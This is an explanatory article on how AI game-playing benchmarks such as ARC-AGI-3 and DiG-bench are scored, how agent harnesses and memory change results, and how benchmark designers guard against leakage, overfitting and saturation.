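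Han and colleagues told the model in its prompt to use as few actions as possible, but ARC-AGI-3's standard prompt, which the human testers also received, mentions only winning. Some of the 57% saving in that comparison with people may therefore reflect the different instructions. Players who don't know that actions count have no particular reason to save them, which makes it harder to read the score as a measure of learning ability alone.

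The official test also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, because completing the level after that would earn less than 4%. But stopping the agent also keeps it from reaching later levels, where it might do better. When Han and colleagues relaxed the limits on actions and time for GPT-5.6 Sol, using images and an otherwise basic harness, its score rose from 47.32 to 51.66. They don't separate the effects of the two limits, but the combined effect wasn't negligible.

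### Counting wins instead

DiG-bench counts only the games an agent wins, so agents are free to experiment. RHAE penalises exploration only when an agent explores more than people did, because its human baseline comes from first attempts and includes the actions people used to explore. This may still discourage a careful agent from checking a theory that most people would act on without testing.

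Battleday and colleagues compared steps on the levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten. People averaged 49 steps and Gemini 46, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.15). But the standard deviations were large (78 and 63), so a few very long levels have a big influence on the averages, and the comparison is weak evidence that the two are equally efficient.

The comparison also leaves out every level that Gemini failed. Gemini won only 18 of the 70 games, while at least one person won each of the 70. It looks about as good as the human players when judged by its steps on the levels it beat, but far worse when judged by wins. This is a good reason to report the completion rate alongside efficiency on completed levels. RHAE avoids the problem by scoring unfinished levels as zero.

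Counting wins has its own drawbacks. An agent that loses on the last level gets the same result as one that never passes the first. Most models had one run per game, so luck could also decide a close game. Resources still matter, because a run that reached its cost or time cap counted as a loss. The cap was $200 per game for most commercial models and 12 hours for most open models.

I expect wins to be the better measure for a benchmark whose rules are hard to discover, where the main question is whether the agent finds the rule at all.

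### Points relative to the median person

A score of 500 may be excellent in one AI GameStore game and poor in another, so Ying and colleagues divide each score by the median human score for that game and multiply by 100. They set results below 1 to 1 and results above 10,000 to 10,000, then take the geometric mean, which for 100 games is the 100th root of their product.

The geometric mean was chosen because game scores can be extremely skewed. Suppose an agent scores 10 on nine games and 5,000 on a tenth, perhaps because it found a simple trick that earns points endlessly. Its ordinary average is 509, which makes it look far better than people, while its geometric mean is about 19.

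The best of the seven models tested, all from 2025, scored 8.5, but the differences among the top six were not statistically significant. On 30% to 40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others they typically scored 10% to 30% of the median, and on a few easy games they beat it.

So 8.5 doesn't describe a typical game, and it depends partly on the minimum the researchers chose. If 35% of the games are at the minimum of 1, the rest have a geometric mean of about 27. If the minimum had been 0.1 and the models had scored that low on those same games, the overall score would have been 3.8. Some minimum is necessary because a single zero would make the whole score zero, but no value is obviously correct.

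Newer results are much higher. Han and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol with their harness on the ten public games three times and got scores of 120, 149 and 140, all above the human median. Ying and colleagues found that models did about as well on the public games as on the full set, so easier games are unlikely to explain most of the improvement. The newer harness probably contributed a lot, and the model may have seen the public games in training. Scores from ten games are also imprecise, as the 29-point range across the three runs shows.

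### Letting a model judge progress

Because PlaySuite's games have no common score, Varghese and colleagues have a vision-language model, Qwen3.5-9B, watch one frame per second of each recording and list the events it sees, with their times. A fixed rule then converts the events into a progress level:

| Level | What the video has to show |
|---|---|
| 0, none | No clear sign that the agent controls the game |
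| 1, minimal | At least two different interactions |
| 2, partial | A higher score, or a new area or level |
| 3, substantial | A completed objective, or both kinds of partial progress |
| 4, completed | Clear evidence that the agent finished the game |

The judge only reports events and doesn't choose the level, so people can check its evidence against the video. The levels are not evenly spaced, so an average of 2 doesn't mean the agent got halfway through its games. Picking up a single coin could be enough for partial progress.

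To test the judge, Varghese and colleagues had six people rate 60 videos. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Alpha was 0.624 for the six people and 0.605 with the judge added as a seventh rater.

The small drop understates how much the judge differs from people, because only six of the 21 pairs among the seven raters include the judge. If alpha were a simple average over pairs, the pairs with the judge would have to average about 0.56. People didn't agree especially well with one another either, so some of the disagreement is probably because the videos are hard to rate.

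Varghese and colleagues also report that the judge came within one level of a person's rating 90.4% of the time, and two people came that close to each other 93.0% of the time. This is a lenient test on a five-level scale, because a judge that rated every video 2 would be within one level of every rating except 0 and 4.

The judge seems accurate enough to compare averages over thousands of games, but not to score an agent on a single game. The videos also came from models that made meaningful progress in only a minority of games. A stronger agent would finish more games, and the judge's accuracy on finished games needs to be tested separately.

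### Measuring improvement with practice

All these scores describe how well an agent plays, usually on its first attempt, but they don't show whether it would improve over repeated attempts. EBR-bench, from the research organisation Epoch AI, tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game in which the player explores a wilderness, mostly by playing cards. The agent gets the rulebook but has to find out which objectives earn points and which strategies work.

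In the standard test in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the opening section of the game ten times and can take notes. The first eight plays are for learning, and the main score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives.

This main score doesn't separate learning from initial skill. An agent that achieves 12 objectives from the start and never improves beats one that improves from 4 to 9. Since late July 2026, Epoch AI has therefore also run each model with only two plays, both scored, and subtracted that result from the ten-play result. Comparing the first and last plays of a single run would be less reliable, because an agent might sacrifice its early plays to experiment.

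Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models' scores at launch stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 plays, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The models also tried few of the possible card decks, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. A strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed one later helped more.

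That finding is now out of date. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten plays than with two in one version of the test, and other leading models achieved two to three more. Outside auditors argued in July that the way the benchmark handled memory held models back, so even these gains may understate what models can learn.

Epoch AI also paid 15 people to play, and 13 completed the study. They had up to 60 hours, and their experience with games, including this one, varied, so not all of them were untrained. The same person couldn't start afresh with only two plays, so Epoch AI compared each person's first two plays with their final scored ones. This could exaggerate human learning if people didn't try hard at first, but Epoch AI reviewed the records and saw no sign of that.

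GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than earlier models, partly by exploiting a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to test broad learning rather than the discovery of one trick. The human results predate the ban, so the top human score may now be harder for a model to reach than it was for the person who set it.

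## Running the agent: how memory and tools change the score

A score depends on the harness as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set with one of ARC Prize's harnesses and 99.9% with the other, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning. The games and scoring rules were the same in both cases.

### What a harness controls

A language model remembers nothing between turns. On each turn it knows only what it learned in training and what the harness sends it. Whoever builds the harness therefore has to decide:

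- how many earlier screens and actions to include
- whether to send back the private reasoning that the model produced before its earlier actions
- what to do when the record gets too long
- whether the model may keep files or write and run code

Even the handling of badly formatted replies can affect the score. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness* accepts either free text that contains an action's name or a structured reply with exactly one action. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness prompts the model again, so the model doesn't lose a move over a formatting mistake.

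According to OpenAI, ARC Prize's official harness in mid-2026 discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. One frame takes up roughly 4,000 characters, so the model could see only about the last 40 frames. People take about 50 actions to finish level 6 of vc33, so even a model that played as efficiently would no longer see the first frames by the end.

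DiG-bench's basic harness is also simple and has no tools, but it keeps the model's reasoning wherever the provider allows it. It had to drop old steps in only 6.1% of runs. Harnesses called "basic" can therefore differ greatly in how much memory they give a model.

### The effect of memory

OpenAI changed two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 environments. Retained reasoning sends the model's earlier private reasoning back to it on later turns, and compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on, while producing about a sixth as many output tokens. It spent less time thinking before each action because it no longer had to work out the game from scratch. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

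These figures don't show how much each setting contributed. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its model is better than the official score suggests. But ARC Prize later also found a large effect when it tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private set.

ARC Prize now calls its minimal harness the Standard harness. It lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's maker. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows ARC Prize's results on the semi-private set for each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before answering.

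| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

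The reasoning setting greatly affected the score with the Standard harness but barely affected it with the Provider Adapter. The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each harness's best result, achieved at different reasoning settings. The gap between the harnesses is 45 points when both are set to high and 36 points when both are set to max.

The Standard runs also cost more at every setting, presumably because the model kept rediscovering things it had already worked out. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

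Astra unexpectedly scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning. A model without private reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. Chance could also have contributed, since ARC Prize uses a single run for each score.

With the Standard harness, a model has to write down whatever it will need later. Astra developed a shorthand for this. One of its plans in the environment s5i5 read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where it identified the mechanisms by their colour numbers. The Standard score therefore depends partly on how well a model writes notes for itself, which is a useful skill but a different one from discovering rules.

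### Letting the model write code

Some harnesses also let the model write and run programs, so it can use code to pick out the objects on the screen or search for a route instead of doing everything in its reasoning.

*Schema* tested four model configurations on the public set. They scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with the official harness, and between 45.4% and 62.3% in their makers' own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. These agents combine code with persistent notes, so the gain doesn't come from code alone.

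NVIDIA (2026) reported a perfect score of 100 on the public set with Claude Opus 5 in its AVO system, a coding agent first used to speed up programs that run on graphics chips. The main agent repeatedly plans, tries something and evaluates the result, and its memory lasts throughout the run. A supervisor monitors its progress and can step in when it gets stuck. The system completed all 183 levels with 12% fewer actions than Han and colleagues' visual harness, which had also scored 100 with Opus 5.

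NVIDIA describes this as raising Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but ARC Prize measured Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set, so the two figures come from different games. It isn't clear which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder than the public ones, but ARC Prize's current testing policy says the public set is harder than the semi-private set. GPT-5.6 Sol's results with the official harness fit the first description: it scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private set. The choice of set could explain some of the 70-point difference, but probably not most of it. Opus 5's training data also runs to May 2026, two months after the public games came out, so it may include them.

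Memory and code tools don't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, an agent harness, to play the public games with both, and it scored only 5.2% in May 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. The entry doesn't name the model, so it's hard to say whether the model or the harness caused the low score.

### How Schema works

The Schema harness has the model write a program that simulates the game. The model can repeat the following steps as often as it likes:

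1. **Write down the rules.** The model writes a program, P, that describes the objects on the screen and what each action does to them. P takes the current observation oₜ, an action aₜ and an internal state zₜ, which stores information that the screen may not show. It predicts the next observation and updates the internal state: (ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ).
2. **Test them on the past.** The harness runs P on the recorded actions and lists every case where the prediction differs from what happened. P passes if there are none.
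3. **Plan inside the program.** The model picks a target, and a search algorithm looks for actions that reach it in the simulation. The target can be a win or a situation that would test an uncertain rule.
4. **Act and compare.** The harness carries out the plan one action at a time. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the remaining actions and shows the model what happened.

In level 3 of ls20, for example, the program predicted that the symbol the player carries would stay orange, but it turned blue, so the harness stopped the plan. When tested on the full record, the program matched 138 of the 139 transitions. The model added a rule for the colour change, and the program then matched all 139. A search through 795 simulated states found a 15-move solution.

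Testing and searching inside the program don't use game actions, which is a big advantage under RHAE. But a program that fits every observation so far can still be wrong about something the agent hasn't tried. The comparison in step 4 catches such mistakes before the agent wastes many moves on them.

Schema did much better than the ordinary coding agents on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games:

| Model | Coding agent | Schema |
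|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max reasoning | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high reasoning | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

Fable 5 won all 25 games with Schema, compared with 14 in Claude Code, and used 57% as many actions in total as the human baseline.

These models' training data ended in January or February 2026, before the full public set came out, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the results. However, Schema's designers could study the public games but had no access to the private ones, so the scores don't measure how well it would do on ARC-AGI-3 games they had never seen.

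To find out which parts of the harness matter, the researchers removed them one at a time. They ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games whose human baselines had the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No testing on past actions | 62.3% |
| No search tool | 59.2% |
| Rules written in prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No comparison while acting | 52.4% |

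The replays show how these parts help. In level 5 of cn04, where pieces have to fit together without overlapping, the agent needed 279 actions with a program and 1,219 with prose, because with prose it kept going back over the rules for connecting the pieces. In level 2 of ls20, the version without comparison assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It took another 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

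The program also serves as long-term memory. In MazeBench, an exploration game with 256 rooms, GPT-6 Astra with Schema learned around action 2,600 that the player slides on ice. About 25,000 actions and at least 20 rounds of compaction later, it used this rule to plan a 38-move route through a new room.

On the 21 public DiG-bench games, the researchers compared Schema with the basic harness, again using GPT-6 Astra:

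| Reasoning setting | Games won, basic harness | Games won, Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Max | 19 | 21 |

At the medium setting, Schema also cut lives lost from 96 to 34. In the game P-3, the player can ask whether strings satisfy a hidden rule, then has to classify new strings and loses a life for each mistake. With Schema, the agent varied the order and number of letters until it found a rule it had missed with the basic harness. Across all three settings, Schema cost an average of $3.40 in tokens per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness.

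DiG-bench came out in August 2026, after Astra's training data ended in April, so these results are good evidence that Schema can help with unfamiliar rules. The gain was much smaller at the max setting, where the basic harness already won all but two games.

### When a better harness doesn't help

Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three public games (ls20, ft09 and vc33). It then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The Duke harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on the TR87 variant but left it at 0.0% on BP35.

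*ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness's success on the games its builders had seen does not carry over to new ones. These two results support that only weakly. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had used, so the results suggest that the harness worked on some new games and not on others. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both later won all 25 public games, including BP35, with another harness, Schema.

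DiG-bench provides stronger evidence that tools have limits. Battleday and colleagues ran five models in agent products or research harnesses on the 20 games in the two hardest of their seven tiers. Three of these models had also played the same games with the basic harness:

- Claude Opus 5 won 40% with the basic harness and did no better in Prime Agent, although Prime Agent had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.
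- Kimi K3 won none with the basic harness and did no better in Kimi Code, which also gave it a larger context window.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro won none with the basic harness and did no better in PRO-LONG, which lets a model search its full history with code.

The other two, Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, had no basic-harness results for comparison.

This is consistent with OpenAI's finding about memory, because DiG-bench's basic harness already keeps the models' reasoning. It also makes sense that tools help more on ARC-AGI-3, where a search program can raise the score by finding a shorter solution. DiG-bench counts only wins, and a search program isn't much use before the player has worked out the rules.

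The test's limits included its use of mostly single runs and its caps on cost and time. Counting only complete wins could also have hidden progress by Kimi K3 and Gemini, which won no games. Schema's gains on DiG-bench came from a newer model and mostly easier games. On the six hardest public games, Astra at max reasoning won four with the basic harness and all six with Schema. That difference is too small to show that Schema succeeds where the other products failed.

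### Which harness is fair?

At launch, ARC Prize's policy was to use no harness for official scores, which in practice meant the simplest possible one, with the same short prompt for every model and no added tools. The foundation wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the work of people who had prepared it for ARC-AGI-3. It compared the test to a person walking into a testing centre for the first time. To show how little a public score can mean, it released a "harness" that gets 100% on the public set by replaying human solutions.

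It put results from specialised harnesses on a separate, self-reported community leaderboard. It also predicted that the best general ideas would eventually become part of the models, as step-by-step reasoning had.

OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official harness withheld ordinary features. OpenAI's models are trained to keep their reasoning during long tasks, and they do so in ChatGPT and Codex. The company argued that a test without these features measures something users rarely encounter.

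François Chollet largely accepted this point. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings available to every user of a provider's interface. He acknowledged that models would then run under different conditions, and found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

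By September ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result for Astra. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now uses both harnesses, and the testing policy requires a label on each result. Code execution and other tools remain off by default, and any use of them must be declared. The policy bans web search because it could leak the semi-private games.

A shared harness ensures that differences between two models' scores don't come from different settings. But the same settings don't affect all models equally. Discarding private reasoning does more harm to a model that relies on it than to one that writes its thoughts in the visible reply. When providers use their own features instead, outsiders can't see everything that happens behind the commercial interface. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model could be using tools behind such an interface even when the harness offers none.

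The Provider Adapter is the fairer choice for comparing a model with people, because human testers had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from earlier moves. The Standard harness is useful for comparing models under strict conditions, as long as nobody treats its result as the most a model can do.

Schema and AVO fall in between. Both are general designs that their builders have used on other tasks, but both needed special connections to ARC-AGI-3, and their published scores come from public games. Their results are best credited to the whole system. ARC Prize takes this view of its own test of Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols in the game tu93.

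### What to report with a score

OpenAI changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 98.6% in its draft announcement to 99.99% in the published version, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). OpenAI said such adjustments were normal and that the harness and reasoning level affect results. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result for the Provider Adapter at max reasoning, while the published figure is close to ARC Prize's 99.9% at high reasoning.

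A report of a score should therefore state:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the end date of its training data
- the harness, including what it remembers, how it shortens long histories and which tools it offers
- the context window, since GPT-5.5 had only 272,000 tokens in DiG-bench, instead of the million it supports, because of the service that hosted it
- the set of games, and whether the harness's designers had seen them
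- the number of runs and how they were combined
- the cost, along with any limits on actions, time or money

Readers can easily overlook which set a score comes from. The Decoder's article compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public set with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private set. The scores also come from different harnesses, so the comparison doesn't show which model is better.

Stated limits also need to be checked against reported runs. ARC Prize's policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all 12 Astra runs in its table cost more.

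GPT-6 Astra's best result was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, in a single run at high reasoning with the Provider Adapter. The run cost $18,817.

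## Keeping the benchmark informative

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3 came close to saturation in less than six months. The table shows leading models' scores on its semi-private set, the 55 held-back environments that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

| 2026 | Model | Minimal harness | Harness with the maker's memory features |
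|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from a news report, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The report doesn't name the set, which is presumably the same one.

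The best score with a minimal harness also rose from 0.5% to 81.2%, so memory features don't explain all of the improvement. But with those features, the benchmark is saturated. Gemini 4 Argon is 2.5 points short of a perfect score, which is about one and a half environments, so a single bad game could account for most of the gap. With the minimal harness, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2 are still 31 points apart, but those scores depend partly on how well a model writes notes for itself.

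ARC Prize's yearly competition uses the other 55 held-back environments, the fully private set. Entries run offline, without the large commercial models, and teams must publish their code to receive a prize. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won the 2026 contest with a score of 72.56%. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

Scores rose even further in the contest on ARC-AGI-2's static puzzles. The best entry in 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In 2026 the winner scored 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%.

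A benchmark that no longer separates the largest models can still measure what small, cheap systems can do. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, The Decoder described both older ARC benchmarks as effectively saturated. That may have been true for the strongest commercial systems, but the best offline entry on ARC-AGI-2 had solved only about a quarter of the puzzles.

### Why a score rises

A score can rise because models have become better at learning new games. It can also rise because the test games leaked, developers trained a model on many similar games, or someone tuned the harness to the benchmark.

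*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting means building or training a system with knowledge of the specific games in the test. Domain-specific overfitting means preparing a system for this type of game in general, for example by training it on similar generated games or building special strategies into its harness.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
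| Better general ability | The model also improves on new games of a different kind, with a harness that nobody fitted to them |
| Leaked games | The score drops on new games of the same kind and difficulty |
| Training on lookalikes | The score holds up on new games of the same kind but drops when the format or type of problem changes |
| A harness fitted to the games | The harness stops helping on another benchmark |

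The number of actions an agent takes can also reveal a leak. For each level, the foundation estimates the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the rules and the goal. It compares this estimate with the fewest actions any tester used on a first attempt, and the difference is roughly the number of extra actions that exploring takes. An agent that keeps matching the estimate in games it has supposedly never seen may already know them. Matching it on a single level is weak evidence, because players sometimes guess right and some levels leave little to explore.

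GPT-6 Astra beat the median tested person on 96% of levels. That isn't suspicious in itself, because the median person also used actions to explore.

A low score can hide an ability that a model already has, so a later rise in score can make the ability seem to have appeared more suddenly than it did. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics, and beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. In the public environment cd82, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. Sol completed all six levels once OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarise its history.

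ARC-AGI-3 scores are probably rising mainly because the systems have really improved. GPT-6 Astra also won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games with the basic harness, even though those games use a different format and came out after its training data ended. Leaks are unlikely to explain the gains in the competition, because the foundation guards the games closely. Tufa Labs, as relayed by ARC Prize, attributes the gains in its prize-winning June entry to image input and better base models, and reports that hand-crafted tools made the results worse.

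None of this rules out training on similar games. Battleday and colleagues suspect that recent models can discover rules in many new games because developers now train them on a vast range of interactive environments. Many short games may then combine features of environments a model has already practised on. If so, the difference between real ability and preparation is one of degree. Practice that helps with both coloured grids and strings of text builds a more general skill than practice that helps only with copies of ARC-AGI-3.

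Narrow systems can show how high a score is possible with little general ability. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, although the two results may come from different puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. Builders could run similar specialised systems on their own games and treat scores below those systems' results as weak evidence of general ability.

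### What Gemini 3 knew about the older puzzles

The static ARC puzzles use the digits 0 to 9 for ten colours. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on them, the prompt contained only the digits and didn't mention ARC-AGI or colours. But the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC uses for those digits.

A model that knew the ten colours but had to guess which digit matched each one would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting two particular digits right. The foundation's conclusion that ARC data is well represented in the model's training is hard to dispute.

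The evidence is weaker on how the data got into the training set and how much it helped. The original puzzles had been public since 2019, so the model could have learned the colour code from ordinary web pages. The fact that it learned the code doesn't show that its training data included any private puzzles, or that Google deliberately trained it on lookalikes.

A builder could measure the effect by assigning the digits to colours at random for each puzzle. The problem stays the same, so if the score drops, some of the original score came from familiarity with the format. ARC-AGI-3 also represents colours as numbers, and its designers avoid giving colours a meaning, so the same check should work there without making the games harder for people.

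### Holding games back

ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public puzzles for every private one, while ARC-AGI-3 has only 25 public environments and 110 private ones. The public environments demonstrate the format and are not meant as training material.

The private games are split into a semi-private set and a fully private set because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its maker's servers. ARC Prize has published 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra, each of which sent the semi-private games to OpenAI. ARC Prize can't check what happens to the games there, so it acknowledges a small risk of leakage. It gives the fully private set to very few partners.

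The foundation could look for leaks by moving some of the fully private games, say ten, to the semi-private set before testing the next model. If the model scored near 100% on the old games but much lower on the new ones, a leak would be a likely explanation, as long as the two groups were equally difficult. The foundation could check their difficulty beforehand by running an open-weight model on its own computers. But each game could serve as a fresh test for a given company only once.

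Keeping games private also prevents outsiders from looking for bugs, repeating the human tests or judging whether a game needs only basic knowledge. For most of ARC-AGI-3, readers have to trust the foundation on these points.

### Similar or different private games?

The private ARC-AGI-3 games use a wider range of mechanics than the public ones and have few mechanics in common with them, so learning how the public games work should help an agent little on the private ones.

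The public games can be a poor guide to what the benchmark measures. The developer of the third-placed entry in June told ARC Prize that tests on the public games didn't reliably predict leaderboard scores. An agent that scores lower on the private games may have overfitted to the public ones, or the private games may just be harder.

DiG-bench's public games include three from each difficulty tier. Battleday and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro won at similar rates on the public and private games, and that people's step efficiency was also similar on both. If a later model does much better on the public games than on the private ones, that would suggest that it has trained on the public games or that someone has fitted its harness to them.

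With 21 public and 49 private games, only a large difference between public and private win rates would be unlikely to arise by chance, roughly 20 percentage points for a model that wins about a quarter of its games. Private games that resemble the public ones also offer less protection, because practice on the public games is more likely to carry over.

A builder could use both designs by making some private games that match the public ones and others that differ. The matching games would help detect overfitting, and the others would test whether the skill transfers.

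### How small the public share should be

AI GameStore makes 10% of its games public, compared with 19% for ARC-AGI-3 and 30% for DiG-bench. A small public share gives developers less to train on and leaves more games for later tests.

Outside researchers can run only the public games. When there are just ten of these, as in AI GameStore, a couple of unusual results can change the average considerably.

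Results on public games also tend to get attention even when they are poor evidence. The foundation never puts them on its official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, but several teams have announced scores at or near 100% on the 25 public games. Keeping the public set small doesn't prevent such scores and may make them easier to reach, because developers have fewer games to prepare for.

### Replacing games and making variants

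Releasing new games is the most direct response to a leak. At ARC-AGI-3's launch, ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop said the foundation planned annual releases up to version 5, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026).

A yearly schedule may be too slow. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% just over five months after the launch, so a benchmark replaced once a year could be saturated for more than half of that time. Releasing smaller batches every few months would keep some games new, but the designers would have to work continuously.

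Designing new games probably costs far more than paying people to test them. Player pay for ARC-AGI-3 came to roughly $400 to $600 per finished environment, so testing replacements for the 55 semi-private games would cost about $22,000 to $33,000, similar to the cost of a single Astra run.

New games also make scores harder to compare over time. If the best score falls from 90% to 70% after an update, the new games may be harder. Builders can check this by running the same unchanged model on both batches, or by keeping some private games in both. The model must still fail some of the games, because one that wins every game in both batches can't show whether one batch is harder.

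Variants of old games take less work to make than new games. Changing the colours, mirroring the map or moving the starting position stops a memorised sequence of moves from working, but makes little difference to an agent that remembers the rules.

Changing a rule is a stronger test. A variant of DiG-bench's P-13, for example, could make Knaves tell the truth when they outnumber the Knights, instead of the other way round. This would reveal whether an agent was relying on the old rule, and an agent that tested its assumptions could still win. But the builder would have to recruit new players to check the variant, because a changed rule can make a game much harder or impossible.

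### Difficulty tiers

DiG-bench divides its 70 games into seven tiers by how difficult they were for models. With the basic harness, Qwen 3.6 27B won one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 and Claude Opus 5 won 50. The lower tiers are useful for comparing weaker models, and the upper tiers for comparing stronger ones.

When DiG-bench came out in August 2026, most of the room for improvement for the strongest models was already in its two hardest tiers. Together, the eight models tested with the basic harness beat 48 of the 50 games in the lower five tiers, but only nine of the 20 in the two hardest. Opus 5 alone beat 42 of the 50 and eight of the 20.

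GPT-6 Astra has since used up much of it, at least on the public games, which include six from the two hardest tiers. Its results don't show how it would do on the 49 private games.

Tiers based on models' results also partly reflect luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of winning each of 40 games and plays each game once. It loses about 20, and the builder puts those in the hard tier. If the same model played those 20 again, it would win about 10 without having improved. Battleday and colleagues used several models, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. Builders can avoid the problem by assigning tiers from one set of runs and reporting scores from another.

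Sorting games by how hard they are for people would give difficulty tiers that don't depend on which models were available. It would also show whether the games that are hard for people are also hard for models. But each game would need enough players to measure success rates properly.

### Does endless generation prevent saturation?

An agent can't practically memorise levels from a generator that can produce billions of them. But if it wins 99% of the levels a generator makes, it will also win about 99% of the next 10,000. Testing on more levels measures its success rate more precisely but doesn't lower it. The small maze game, where one strategy wins every level, is an extreme case.

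Making levels larger often tests endurance more than the ability to discover rules. Once an agent knows what keys do, a maze of 100 by 100 cells only takes longer to solve than a small one. People would also find such a maze tedious, so their advantage over the agent might shrink or disappear.

Generating new rules is more promising, because knowledge of one game may not help with the next. A language model can even write games that it doesn't yet play well, as o1 did for gg-bench. But a model's games may share patterns, such as the tendency toward number games in gg-bench, and an agent can learn those too.

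Developers can also train models on puzzles from a public generator. Because the private tasks come from the same generator, this training can help a model even if no test puzzle leaks.

Generating new games endlessly therefore protects against leaks, but an agent can still master the kind of problem the generator makes. If untrained people have to check the games, their time also limits the supply. At ARC-AGI-3's rate of about an hour of play per candidate game, 1,000 generated games would need about 1,000 hours of human testing.

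### Easy enough for people, hard enough for models

A game benchmark that compares models with untrained people can only get so hard, because some of those people still have to win in a reasonable time. Most other benchmarks can get harder indefinitely. A mathematics test, for instance, can move from school problems to open research questions.

The time between launch and saturation has been shrinking. *ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC-AGI-1 as a durable benchmark from 2019 to 2024. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about a year by The Decoder's account, and ARC-AGI-3 about five months. The foundation took eight months to go from ARC-AGI-3's first preview games to the launch, which is longer than the benchmark lasted.

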